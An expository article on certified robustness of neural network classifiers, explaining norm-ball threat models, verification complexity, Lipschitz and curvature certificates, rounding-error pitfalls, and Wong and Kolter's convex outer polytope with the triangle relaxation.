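# Certified robustness through convex outer bounds on neural networks, compared with gradient and curvature bounds

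## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, alters a neural network's decision about that input. In image classification, the standard setting, a network assigns a picture to one of several classes, and the certificate guarantees that the class stays the same under any change to the pixels within the stated limit. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can cause ordinary networks, even accurate ones, to misclassify an image. They call such an altered input an adversarial example.

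The certificates described here come from two kinds of bound. Convex methods enclose every output the network can reach in a convex set, a shape simple enough to search completely, and check that every point in it gives the same class. Gradient and curvature methods compute an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the input moves.

### Scores, margins and norm balls

A classification network turns a list of numbers, such as pixel values, into one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each number separately. Most work on certificates concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero;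 one such unit is called a neuron.

The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. If the correct class scores 7 and two rivals score 5 and 1, the margins are 2 and 6. The network chooses the correct class as long as every margin is positive, so proving robustness means showing that the smallest margin stays above zero for all permitted inputs.

The permitted inputs form a norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ norm measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box in which each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Pixel values are usually scaled from 0 to 1, and typical ℓ∞ radii on that scale are 0.1 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255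 (about 0.031, or 8 of 255 brightness steps) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Radii in different norms are not comparable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which lets every pixel change by 0.1, allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.8. A common ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change one of the image's 3,072 values by half its range, or all of them by about 0.009 each. Neither ball captures what looks similar to a person, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can put it far outside both. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats the norm ball as a threat model, a precise statement of what an adversary may do, not as a theory of perception.

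### The radius from above and from below

An input's true radius is the distance from it to the nearest point where the decision changes. Finding this radius exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds on it.

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the decision. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the norm ball, steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, moves the point back into the ball if the step left it, and repeats. If PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the true radius is at most 0.05. If it finds nothing, the true radius might be larger than the ball's radius, or the search might have missed an adversarial example inside the ball.

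A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius. If all margins provably stay positive within distance 0.025 of the input, the true radius is at least 0.025. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a given method can produce a proof, so it never exceeds the true radius. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) finds it by binary search, computing a lower bound on the margin at each ε it tries.

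*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact verifier of the same name and tested it on a 300-ReLU network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one of the five inputs tested, the verifier found an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that none exists within 0.025. The true radius for that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and further runs could narrow the interval as far as computing time allows.

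On larger networks, a gap tends to remain between the certified radius and the radius at which an attack succeeds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared PGD with certificates from convex bounds on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the radius at which PGD succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Between the two radii, it is unknown whether the network is robust. PGD may have missed an adversarial example, or the proof method may be too weak to show that none exists.

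Over a whole test set, the corresponding measure is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a fixed radius. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an MNIST network with a proven error below 5.8% against every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 0.1, so its certified accuracy at that radius exceeds 94.2%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed the network's accuracy under attacks within the same radius. The definition requires correct classification because a method can certify that a prediction is constant over a ball without knowing the right label, and, as Wong and Kolter point out, that prediction may be wrong.

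### Why researchers wanted proofs

Until about 2018, researchers justified most defences against adversarial examples by running known attacks on the modified network and reporting that few succeeded. These defences have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, excluding the two that came with proofs. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's own paper. Wong and Kolter remark that many of that year's defences were broken before the conference had finished reviewing them.

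Much of the trouble came from attacks such as PGD relying on the gradient. A defence that makes the gradient useless will stop PGD without removing the adversarial examples, and a better attack then finds them. Researchers began designing attacks for each specific defence, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences that researchers had tried to evaluate this way.

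Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing cannot show this, because a norm ball contains too many points to try.

### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to determine whether any change to the input within that radius can change the network's decision. It is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it also settles every case, given enough time. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes settling a case as producing either an input that violates the requirement or a proof that none exists.

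A certificate is a proof only if the method that produces it is sound. Verifiers compute with rounded numbers, which can compromise soundness, and *Reluplex* lists replaying its results in precise arithmetic as future work. A method does not have to be complete. Wong and Kolter's method is sound but incomplete, so it misses no adversarial example within the radius but also flags some safe inputs. A sound, incomplete verifier answers either "certified" or "don't know".

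Verifiers are allowed to answer "don't know" because an exact answer can take too much computation. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

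*Reluplex* argues for this by building a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up its n clauses, and the sum reaches n exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

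Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired faults in both halves of the original proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a device to keep each one near 0 or 1, but the device in *Reluplex* also accepts 0.5. The other half, the proof that the problem belongs to NP, used the violating input as the short evidence without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

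The hard part is choosing which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero). Once that pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although *Reluplex* had to split only a small fraction of the ReLUs into on and off cases. Its running time still rose steeply with the radius. For another of the five inputs, a proof at radius 0.01 took 6 seconds and a proof at 0.1 took about four hours.

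Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A certificate states that the network's decision holds for every input in the ball. Determining whether that is true is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. An adversarial example is short evidence of failure, but nobody expects equally short evidence of robustness to exist in every case.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Having few inputs does not help much either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that enumerating the regions on which the network is linear is close to the best possible method, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. Enumeration takes time that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d), for ℓ layers of n neurons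 and d inputs. Small random changes to the weights do not reliably remove the hard cases. Soltanalian shows that even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

These are worst-case results, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. They also depend on unproven assumptions, the most basic of which is that P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. That question was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work well on the problems people care about, a possibility that complete verifiers rely on.

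### Convex sets, linear programs and weak duality

The alternative is to replace the hard problem with an easier one whose answer can err only by understating the network's robustness. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a box but not a crescent. Minimising a linear function over a convex set is tractable because the search cannot get stuck at a point that is the lowest nearby but not the lowest overall.

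The outputs that a ReLU network can reach from a norm ball generally form a nonconvex set. Convex methods therefore work with a larger, convex set that contains it, such as the convex outer polytope of Wong and Kolter. If the margin is positive everywhere on the larger set, it is positive for every output the network can reach from the ball. The larger set also contains points that no input in the ball produces, and if the margin is negative at one of those, the method fails to certify an input that may be safe.

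When flat surfaces bound the convex set, finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time, but solving one with a variable for every neuron is still slow when it must be repeated for every image and every rival class. The dual problem provides a way around this. It is a second linear program whose solution is the best lower bound on the smallest margin obtainable by combining the constraints of the first.

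Suppose we want to minimise 2a + 3b, where a and b are nonnegative and a + b ≥ 4. Multiplying the constraint by a weight y ≥ 0 gives y(a + b) ≥ 4y. If y is also at most 2, then 2a + 3b is at least y(a + b), and therefore at least 4y. So y = 1.5 proves that the minimum is at least 6, and y = 2 proves that it is at least 8, which is the exact answer. The dual problem is to find the y that gives the best bound. Weak duality means that every feasible y, which here is any y satisfying 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, gives a valid lower bound, even if it is a poor choice.

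For certificates this gives a chain of inequalities:

dual value at any feasible point ≤ smallest margin over the convex set ≤ smallest true margin.

If the number on the left is positive, the input is certified. A method doesn't have to solve either linear program to optimality, because a poor dual point loosens the bound but keeps it valid. A quick estimate of the dual point can therefore still give a proof.

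### Slopes, Lipschitz constants and curvature

Gradient methods bound how quickly a margin can fall, rather than bounding the set of outputs. Suppose a network takes a single number as input, the margin at the current input is 2, and the margin's slope is never steeper than 4. Moving the input by t then lowers the margin by at most 4t. The margin stays positive as long as t is below 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5.

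The limit of 4 is a Lipschitz constant, the most a function can change per unit change of its input. With many inputs, the gradient replaces the single slope and lists the margin's slope along each coordinate. For a given gradient, how far a perturbation can lower the margin depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. If a margin on MNIST were linear, with a slope of 0.05 along each of the 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 could lower it by 3.92, because the small changes to all the pixels add up. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 could lower it by only 0.14. Zhao states the general rule, which has the same form as the example, that the decision holds throughout the ball of radius ε if every margin exceeds ε times its own Lipschitz constant L for that norm.

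But L has to be a proven limit. Measuring the slope at many sample points and taking a high value can miss the steepest place, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that CLEVER, a well-known estimate of this kind, can give a radius larger than the true one. Froese and colleagues prove that computing L exactly is also NP-hard for ReLU networks, so practical methods use an upper limit on L. This keeps the certificate valid, but a loose limit reduces the certified radius. In the example above, a limit of 40 instead of 4 would shrink it from 0.5 to 0.05.

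A curvature certificate also uses a limit on the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. With many inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. In the example with a margin of 2, if the slope at the current input has size 1 and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, then after a move of t the margin is at least 2 − t − t², which stays positive until t reaches 1. That radius is twice the one from the slope limit of 4, because the margin is fairly flat at this input. If the slope at the input were 4, the same calculation would give 2 − 4t − t² and a radius of about 0.45, slightly worse than the plain Lipschitz bound. Curvature certificates also need a smooth activation. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite limit on the second derivative can hold there.

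## 2013 onward: certificates from layer norms and gradients

The slope argument works for any number of inputs and in any norm. Let m(x) be the margin against one rival class at input x, and let L be the margin's Lipschitz constant in the chosen norm. By the definition of L, a perturbation δ changes the margin by at most L‖δ‖, so

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L. With several rival classes j, the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios:

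r = min over j of m_j(x) / L_j.

L depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For a differentiable margin, L is the maximum dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. In the earlier MNIST example, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 39.2 and its ℓ2 norm is 1.4, which is why an ℓ∞ perturbation lowered the margin 28 times as much as an ℓ2 perturbation of the same size.

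L must be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, not of the individual scores, because two scores can each change quickly while their difference barely changes. Some methods bound only a Lipschitz constant K for the whole vector of scores, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The margin is the difference of two entries in that vector, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √2 K.

The formula is easy to prove. Research since 2013 has mostly focused on finding a valid L that is small and quick to compute.

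### Multiplying the layer norms

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced adversarial examples, also gave the simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. A layer's weight matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, also called its operator norm. ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1, never increases distances, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. The whole network's constant is therefore at most the product of the layer norms.

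If every layer has norm 3, the product of the layer norms grows exponentially with depth, from 9 with two layers to 729 with six and 59,049 with ten. If the margin's Lipschitz constant equals that product, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 1.1 with two layers, 0.014 with six and 0.00017 with ten.

Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer norms of AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers, and found values between 2.75 and 11. The product of these norms is about 793,000, excluding the contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own constants. A margin of 10 would then certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues used the norms to diagnose instability, and noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples but a large one does not imply that they exist. They also suggested penalising the layer norms during training.

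The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound because the network reaches it only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. For example, a network's first layer might multiply one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.1, and its second layer, after a ReLU, might multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and the other by 3. The product of the norms is then 9, but the network scales any change to the input by at most 0.3.

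### Looking only near the input

A certificate for one input does not need a constant that holds everywhere. A good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep at the boundaries between classes, so the steepest boundary anywhere determines the global constant, even for inputs far away from it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced it with a local constant L_j(R), the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within distance R of the input. Their guarantee is

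r = max over R > 0 of min( R, min over j of m_j(x) / L_j(R) ).

The proof adds up the margin's slope along the straight line from x to x + δ. No slope exceeds L_j(R) inside the ball of radius R, so the margin cannot fall by more than L_j(R)‖δ‖. The gradient bound holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius can't exceed R. Enlarging R raises that cap but also raises L_j(R), and a binary search finds the R that gives the largest certified radius.

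In the earlier one-input example, with a margin of 2, a slope of 1 at the input and a second derivative of at most 2, the slope within distance R is at most 1 + 2R. The best radius solves 2/(1 + 2R) = R, which gives about 0.78, between the 0.5 from the global slope limit and the 1 from the curvature calculation. The local bound gives a smaller radius than the curvature calculation because it assumes the steepest slope in the ball along the whole path. It also covers slopes between any two points in the ball, although a certificate only has to compare x with the other points. Work from 2024 onward uses this fact to obtain better bounds from constants anchored at x.

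The theorem covers any classifier with continuous gradients and any ℓp norm, but using it requires an upper bound on L_j(R). Hein and Andriushchenko derived this bound only for the ℓ2 norm and two families of classifiers. The first is kernel methods with a Gaussian kernel, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. The second is networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. In such a network, the gradient is a sum over hidden neurons, each contributing its weights times the slope of its activation. That slope increases with the neuron's input, so the neuron's smallest and largest inputs over the ball give its smallest and largest slopes.

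They tested networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the radius from the global constant averaged between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local one, depending on the dataset and the training method. Training with a penalty on the differences between the scores' gradients improved the guarantees on MNIST, but not significantly on CIFAR-10. Deriving the guarantee for networks with more layers requires following almost every path through the network separately, and the computation grows rapidly. For 32-layer networks they could report only the distances at which attacks succeeded, and they named tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

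### CLEVER, an estimate of the local constant

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to ReLU networks, using one-sided slopes where the gradient does not exist. Its score, CLEVER, uses an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant instead of a bound, which made the method fast enough for ImageNet classifiers.

CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, computes the size of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. The true maximum probably lies above all 500 values. According to extreme value theory, if the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. CLEVER therefore estimates the true maximum by fitting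 a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 values and taking its upper end, which it uses as the Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this constant, capped at the radius of the ball.

A statistical test accepted the fit for nearly all images. But even with a good fit, the samples can miss a steeper point, and the score can then exceed the true radius.

The original experiments include cases of this. For up to 25% of images, the Inception-v3 classifier's ℓ2 score was larger than the distance to an adversarial example that an attack had already found. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%. On an MNIST network that Weng and colleagues tested with a capped version of the ReLU, even the average score was too high, at 3.31 compared with an average attack distance of 2.35 for the same targets.

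In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He also showed a specific problem with gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to methods such as PGD. If a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, its scores are constant except where a pixel jumps to the next level. The gradient is then zero at practically every sampled point, and CLEVER returns the highest score it can. CLEVER is therefore unreliable when gradient masking stops attacks, which is when researchers especially need an alternative to them.

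In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded with a method for networks whose input transformation is not differentiable. They combined CLEVER with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye and colleagues had used to break defences. This technique applies the real transformation in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Weng and colleagues demonstrated the combined method on a 121-layer ImageNet network. It handles masking from a known transformation, such as the rounding step above, but its output is still an estimate. The paper also proposes a second-order score for twice-differentiable networks, which is also estimated by sampling.

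### Bounding the Jacobian layer by layer

Proving a local bound for a deep network requires a limit on the gradient at every point of the ball. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers it is

J = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Only the D's change from one input to another.

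Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, starts with pre-activation bounds, the lower and upper limits on each neuron's input over the ball. It takes them from Fast-Lin, a companion method based on linear bounds. If both limits are positive, the neuron is on throughout the ball and its entry in D is 1. If both are negative, the entry is 0. An unstable neuron has limits on either side of zero, so its entry could be 0 or 1. Fast-Lip carries these ranges through the matrix product layer by layer to get a range for every entry of the gradient, then computes L from the worst values.

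A network with one input x and three hidden neurons shows how a local gradient bound can certify a larger radius than the product of the layer norms. Its margin is 2 ReLU(2x + 1) − 3 ReLU(x) + 4 ReLU(−3x − 4) − 1, which equals 1 at x = 0. For x between −0.25 and 0.25, the first neuron is always on and adds 4 to the slope, the second adds between −3 and 0, and the third is always off and adds nothing. The slope therefore lies between 1 and 4, so the certified radius is 1/4 = 0.25. This is also the true radius, since the margin reaches zero at x = −0.25. The product of the layer norms is about 20, which certifies a radius of only about 0.05.

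The advantage shrinks as the ball grows. More neurons become unstable, and the ranges widen at every layer, because the method treats entries that depend on the same neurons as if they could take their worst values independently. RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) uses a tighter recursion to compute lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian, and also handles activations other than the ReLU.

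### LipSDP and LipLT

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats all the layers together. It compares two arbitrary inputs. If a ReLU's input differs by Δz between them, and its output by Δh, then

Δh (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0,

because the output moves in the same direction as the input, and never further. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a weight λ ≥ 0 and adds them up. It then looks for the largest number F for which

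‖Δx‖² − F ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ λ Δh (Δz − Δh)

holds for all values of Δx and Δh, where Δx is the difference between the inputs and Δf the difference between the outputs. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so ‖Δf‖ is at most ‖Δx‖/√F, and 1/√F is a valid ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

Finding the best F is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that requires a matrix built from the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. As with the linear programs of the previous section, any weights that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal. In the two-layer example above, where the product of norms is 9, LipSDP gives exactly 0.3. A version that needs less computation uses one weight per layer instead of one per neuron and gives 4.5.

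The semidefinite program requires a lot of computation for deep networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested networks of 30 to 70 layers with a one-hour limit. To use LipSDP, they had to split the networks into ten-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' Lipschitz constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the layer-norm product.

LipLT avoids the semidefinite program. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for use during training, when the bound has to be recomputed as the weights change. The method uses a loop transformation, a device from control theory that splits the activation into a linear part and a remainder. For the ReLU the split is

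ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear halves of successive layers combine into an ordinary matrix product, in which stretching in one layer can cancel against shrinking in the next. Only the remainders need the pessimistic product of norms. For two layers the bound is

½ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖,

which is never worse than the plain product. In the example it equals 0.15 + 4.5 = 4.65. For deeper networks LipLT applies the split at every layer, and the calculation needs only the norms of matrix products.

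### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

A network can also be designed to have a small layer-norm product. If every layer has norm at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth, and the certified ℓ2 radius is at least the smallest margin divided by √2. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and one division.

Orthogonal matrices are natural building blocks, because they preserve all distances. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, survey ways to produce them during training. The Cayley transform takes a matrix B whose transpose is −B and returns

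(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. Training can adjust B freely, though the transform cannot reach orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. Björck orthogonalisation instead starts from an ordinary weight matrix W and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), in its simplest form. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

The restriction limits which functions a network can represent. A network can give an input a large certified radius only if its margin there is large, and with a Lipschitz constant of 1 the margin can grow only gradually with distance. ReLUs make a large margin harder to reach. Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 that ReLU networks with ℓ2 norm-constrained layers cannot represent even the absolute value function, because every ReLU that switches off removes some of the slope. They proposed an activation that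 sorts its inputs instead, which preserves the gradient's size because it only reorders the values.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

For an existing network, Xu and Sivaranjani combine LipSDP with local information. Their method splits the large semidefinite program into one small problem per layer and passes each layer a matrix that summarises the earlier ones, so computation grows linearly with depth. The fastest variant has a closed-form solution at each layer and solves no semidefinite program.

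The local information narrows the range of slopes that each activation can have, which never makes the optimal bound worse. For each neuron, the method bounds how far the pre-activation can move as the input varies within the ball, then works out the activation's slopes over that range alone. The slope of tanh, for example, can be anything up to 1, but it stays between about 0.01 and 0.07 when the pre-activation is between 2 and 3.

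On a random 30-layer network, the product of norms was 3 × 10¹⁰. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball, the local bounds from the two more accurate variants fell towards 0.0015, the size of the gradient at the centre. No valid bound can be smaller than that. For some random networks, the most accurate variant gave a constant over a billion times smaller than the split version of LipSDP, though this compares a local constant with a global one.

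The test on actual certificates is much smaller. It uses one MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, ELU activations (a smoother variant of the ReLU) and a training penalty on the size of the Jacobian. The layer-norm product for this network is 236.43. Over 20 inputs, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 6.14 times the mean radius obtained from that product. The product is the weakest baseline available, and the penalty favours certificates that exploit small gradients, so the factor may not hold for ordinary networks.

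### Certificates and rounding errors

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. They also assume that the certifier's code matches the mathematics. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues released for globally robust networks, which use Lipschitz constants in training and certify with the layer-norm product. An attacker could make this code compute tiny Lipschitz constants by repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubling those of the last, which leaves the true constants essentially unchanged. For an ordinary MNIST network, the code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

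They also identified a flaw in power iteration, the usual way of computing a layer norm. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the matrix stretches it. The estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early can leave it too small and produce a false certificate. Their own certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above, and computes in exact fractions. They proved the code correct with Dafny, a program-verification tool.

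Rounding in the network itself can also invalidate a certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the looseness of Lipschitz bounds does not always absorb this rounding error. For each of three networks run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found certified inputs whose decision changed within the certified distance, but only at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the radii used in practice, 0.141 to 0.3, found no false certificates among the test images.

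An attacker who controls the weights can do better. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the small differences that determine the classification pick up large rounding errors. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same method produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

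A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the ball. The margin must then exceed Lε by enough to cover that error. He proved the theory in Rocq, a proof checker, but the certifier in his experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof.

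The extra requirement reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. On four of five image networks, the certifier verified more inputs than GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds that also accounts for rounding. The two nearly tied on the fifth. The certifier was also more than ten times faster. All five networks were trained with Leino and colleagues' method, which keeps the global Lipschitz constant small and so suits this kind of certificate.

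## 2017 and 2018: the convex outer polytope and its dual network

In November 2017 Wong and Kolter released a method that bounds a network's output scores instead of how fast they change. It can certify an existing network, but they used it mainly for training, adjusting the weights to improve the bound.

### From the norm ball to the outer polytope

Call the input z₁. Layer i, with weight matrix Wᵢ and constants bᵢ, computes

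ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ zᵢ + bᵢ,

and every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, so that zᵢ₊₁ = max(ẑᵢ₊₁, 0). The hat marks a neuron's pre-activation, and the same letter without a hat is the neuron's output. The last vector, ẑₖ, holds the class scores. As the input ranges over the norm ball, ẑₖ ranges over a set that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope.

The ReLUs make this set nonconvex. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, and multiplying a box by a matrix produces another convex shape with flat sides, but a ReLU bends the shape wherever a coordinate changes sign. For example, the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 2) passes through (0, 1). Applying a ReLU to each coordinate turns the segment into a path from (0, 0) up to (0, 1) and then diagonally to (1, 2), which does not contain the straight line between its ends. After several layers the set can have a very large number of such bends. Wong and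 Kolter therefore replace each ReLU that causes a bend with a convex region that contains its graph.

### The triangle relaxation

Let ℓ and u be the lower and upper pre-activation bounds of a neuron. Neurons that are always on or always off are already linear over the ball and need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, where ℓ is negative and u positive, the method replaces z = max(ẑ, 0) with three inequalities:

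z ≥ 0,

z ≥ ẑ,

z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The boundary of the last inequality is the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. Together the inequalities define a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The pairs of pre-activation and output that the ReLU can produce form two sides of this triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. The name "triangle relaxation" came later, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) uses it for this convex hull of a single ReLU.

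The triangle's area is u|ℓ|/2, so it depends heavily on how tight the pre-activation bounds ℓ and u are. Halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used these inequalities in a complete verifier. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver chooses which ReLUs are on and which are off, and a linear program built from the triangles rules out many partial choices before the solver has to try all their completions. Ehlers obtained initial pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the linear program. The tighter bounds gave smaller triangles and hence a tighter linear program, so the step can be repeated.

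### An example with two neurons

A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its output is the sum of their ReLUs. The problem is to find the largest possible output.

The exact maximum is 2. If both neurons are on, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2.

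Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a separate range for each neuron. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, and adding the two upper limits gives an upper bound of 4. But the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once, which IBP doesn't take into account.

The triangle relaxation gives 3. With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each neuron is z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

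output ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

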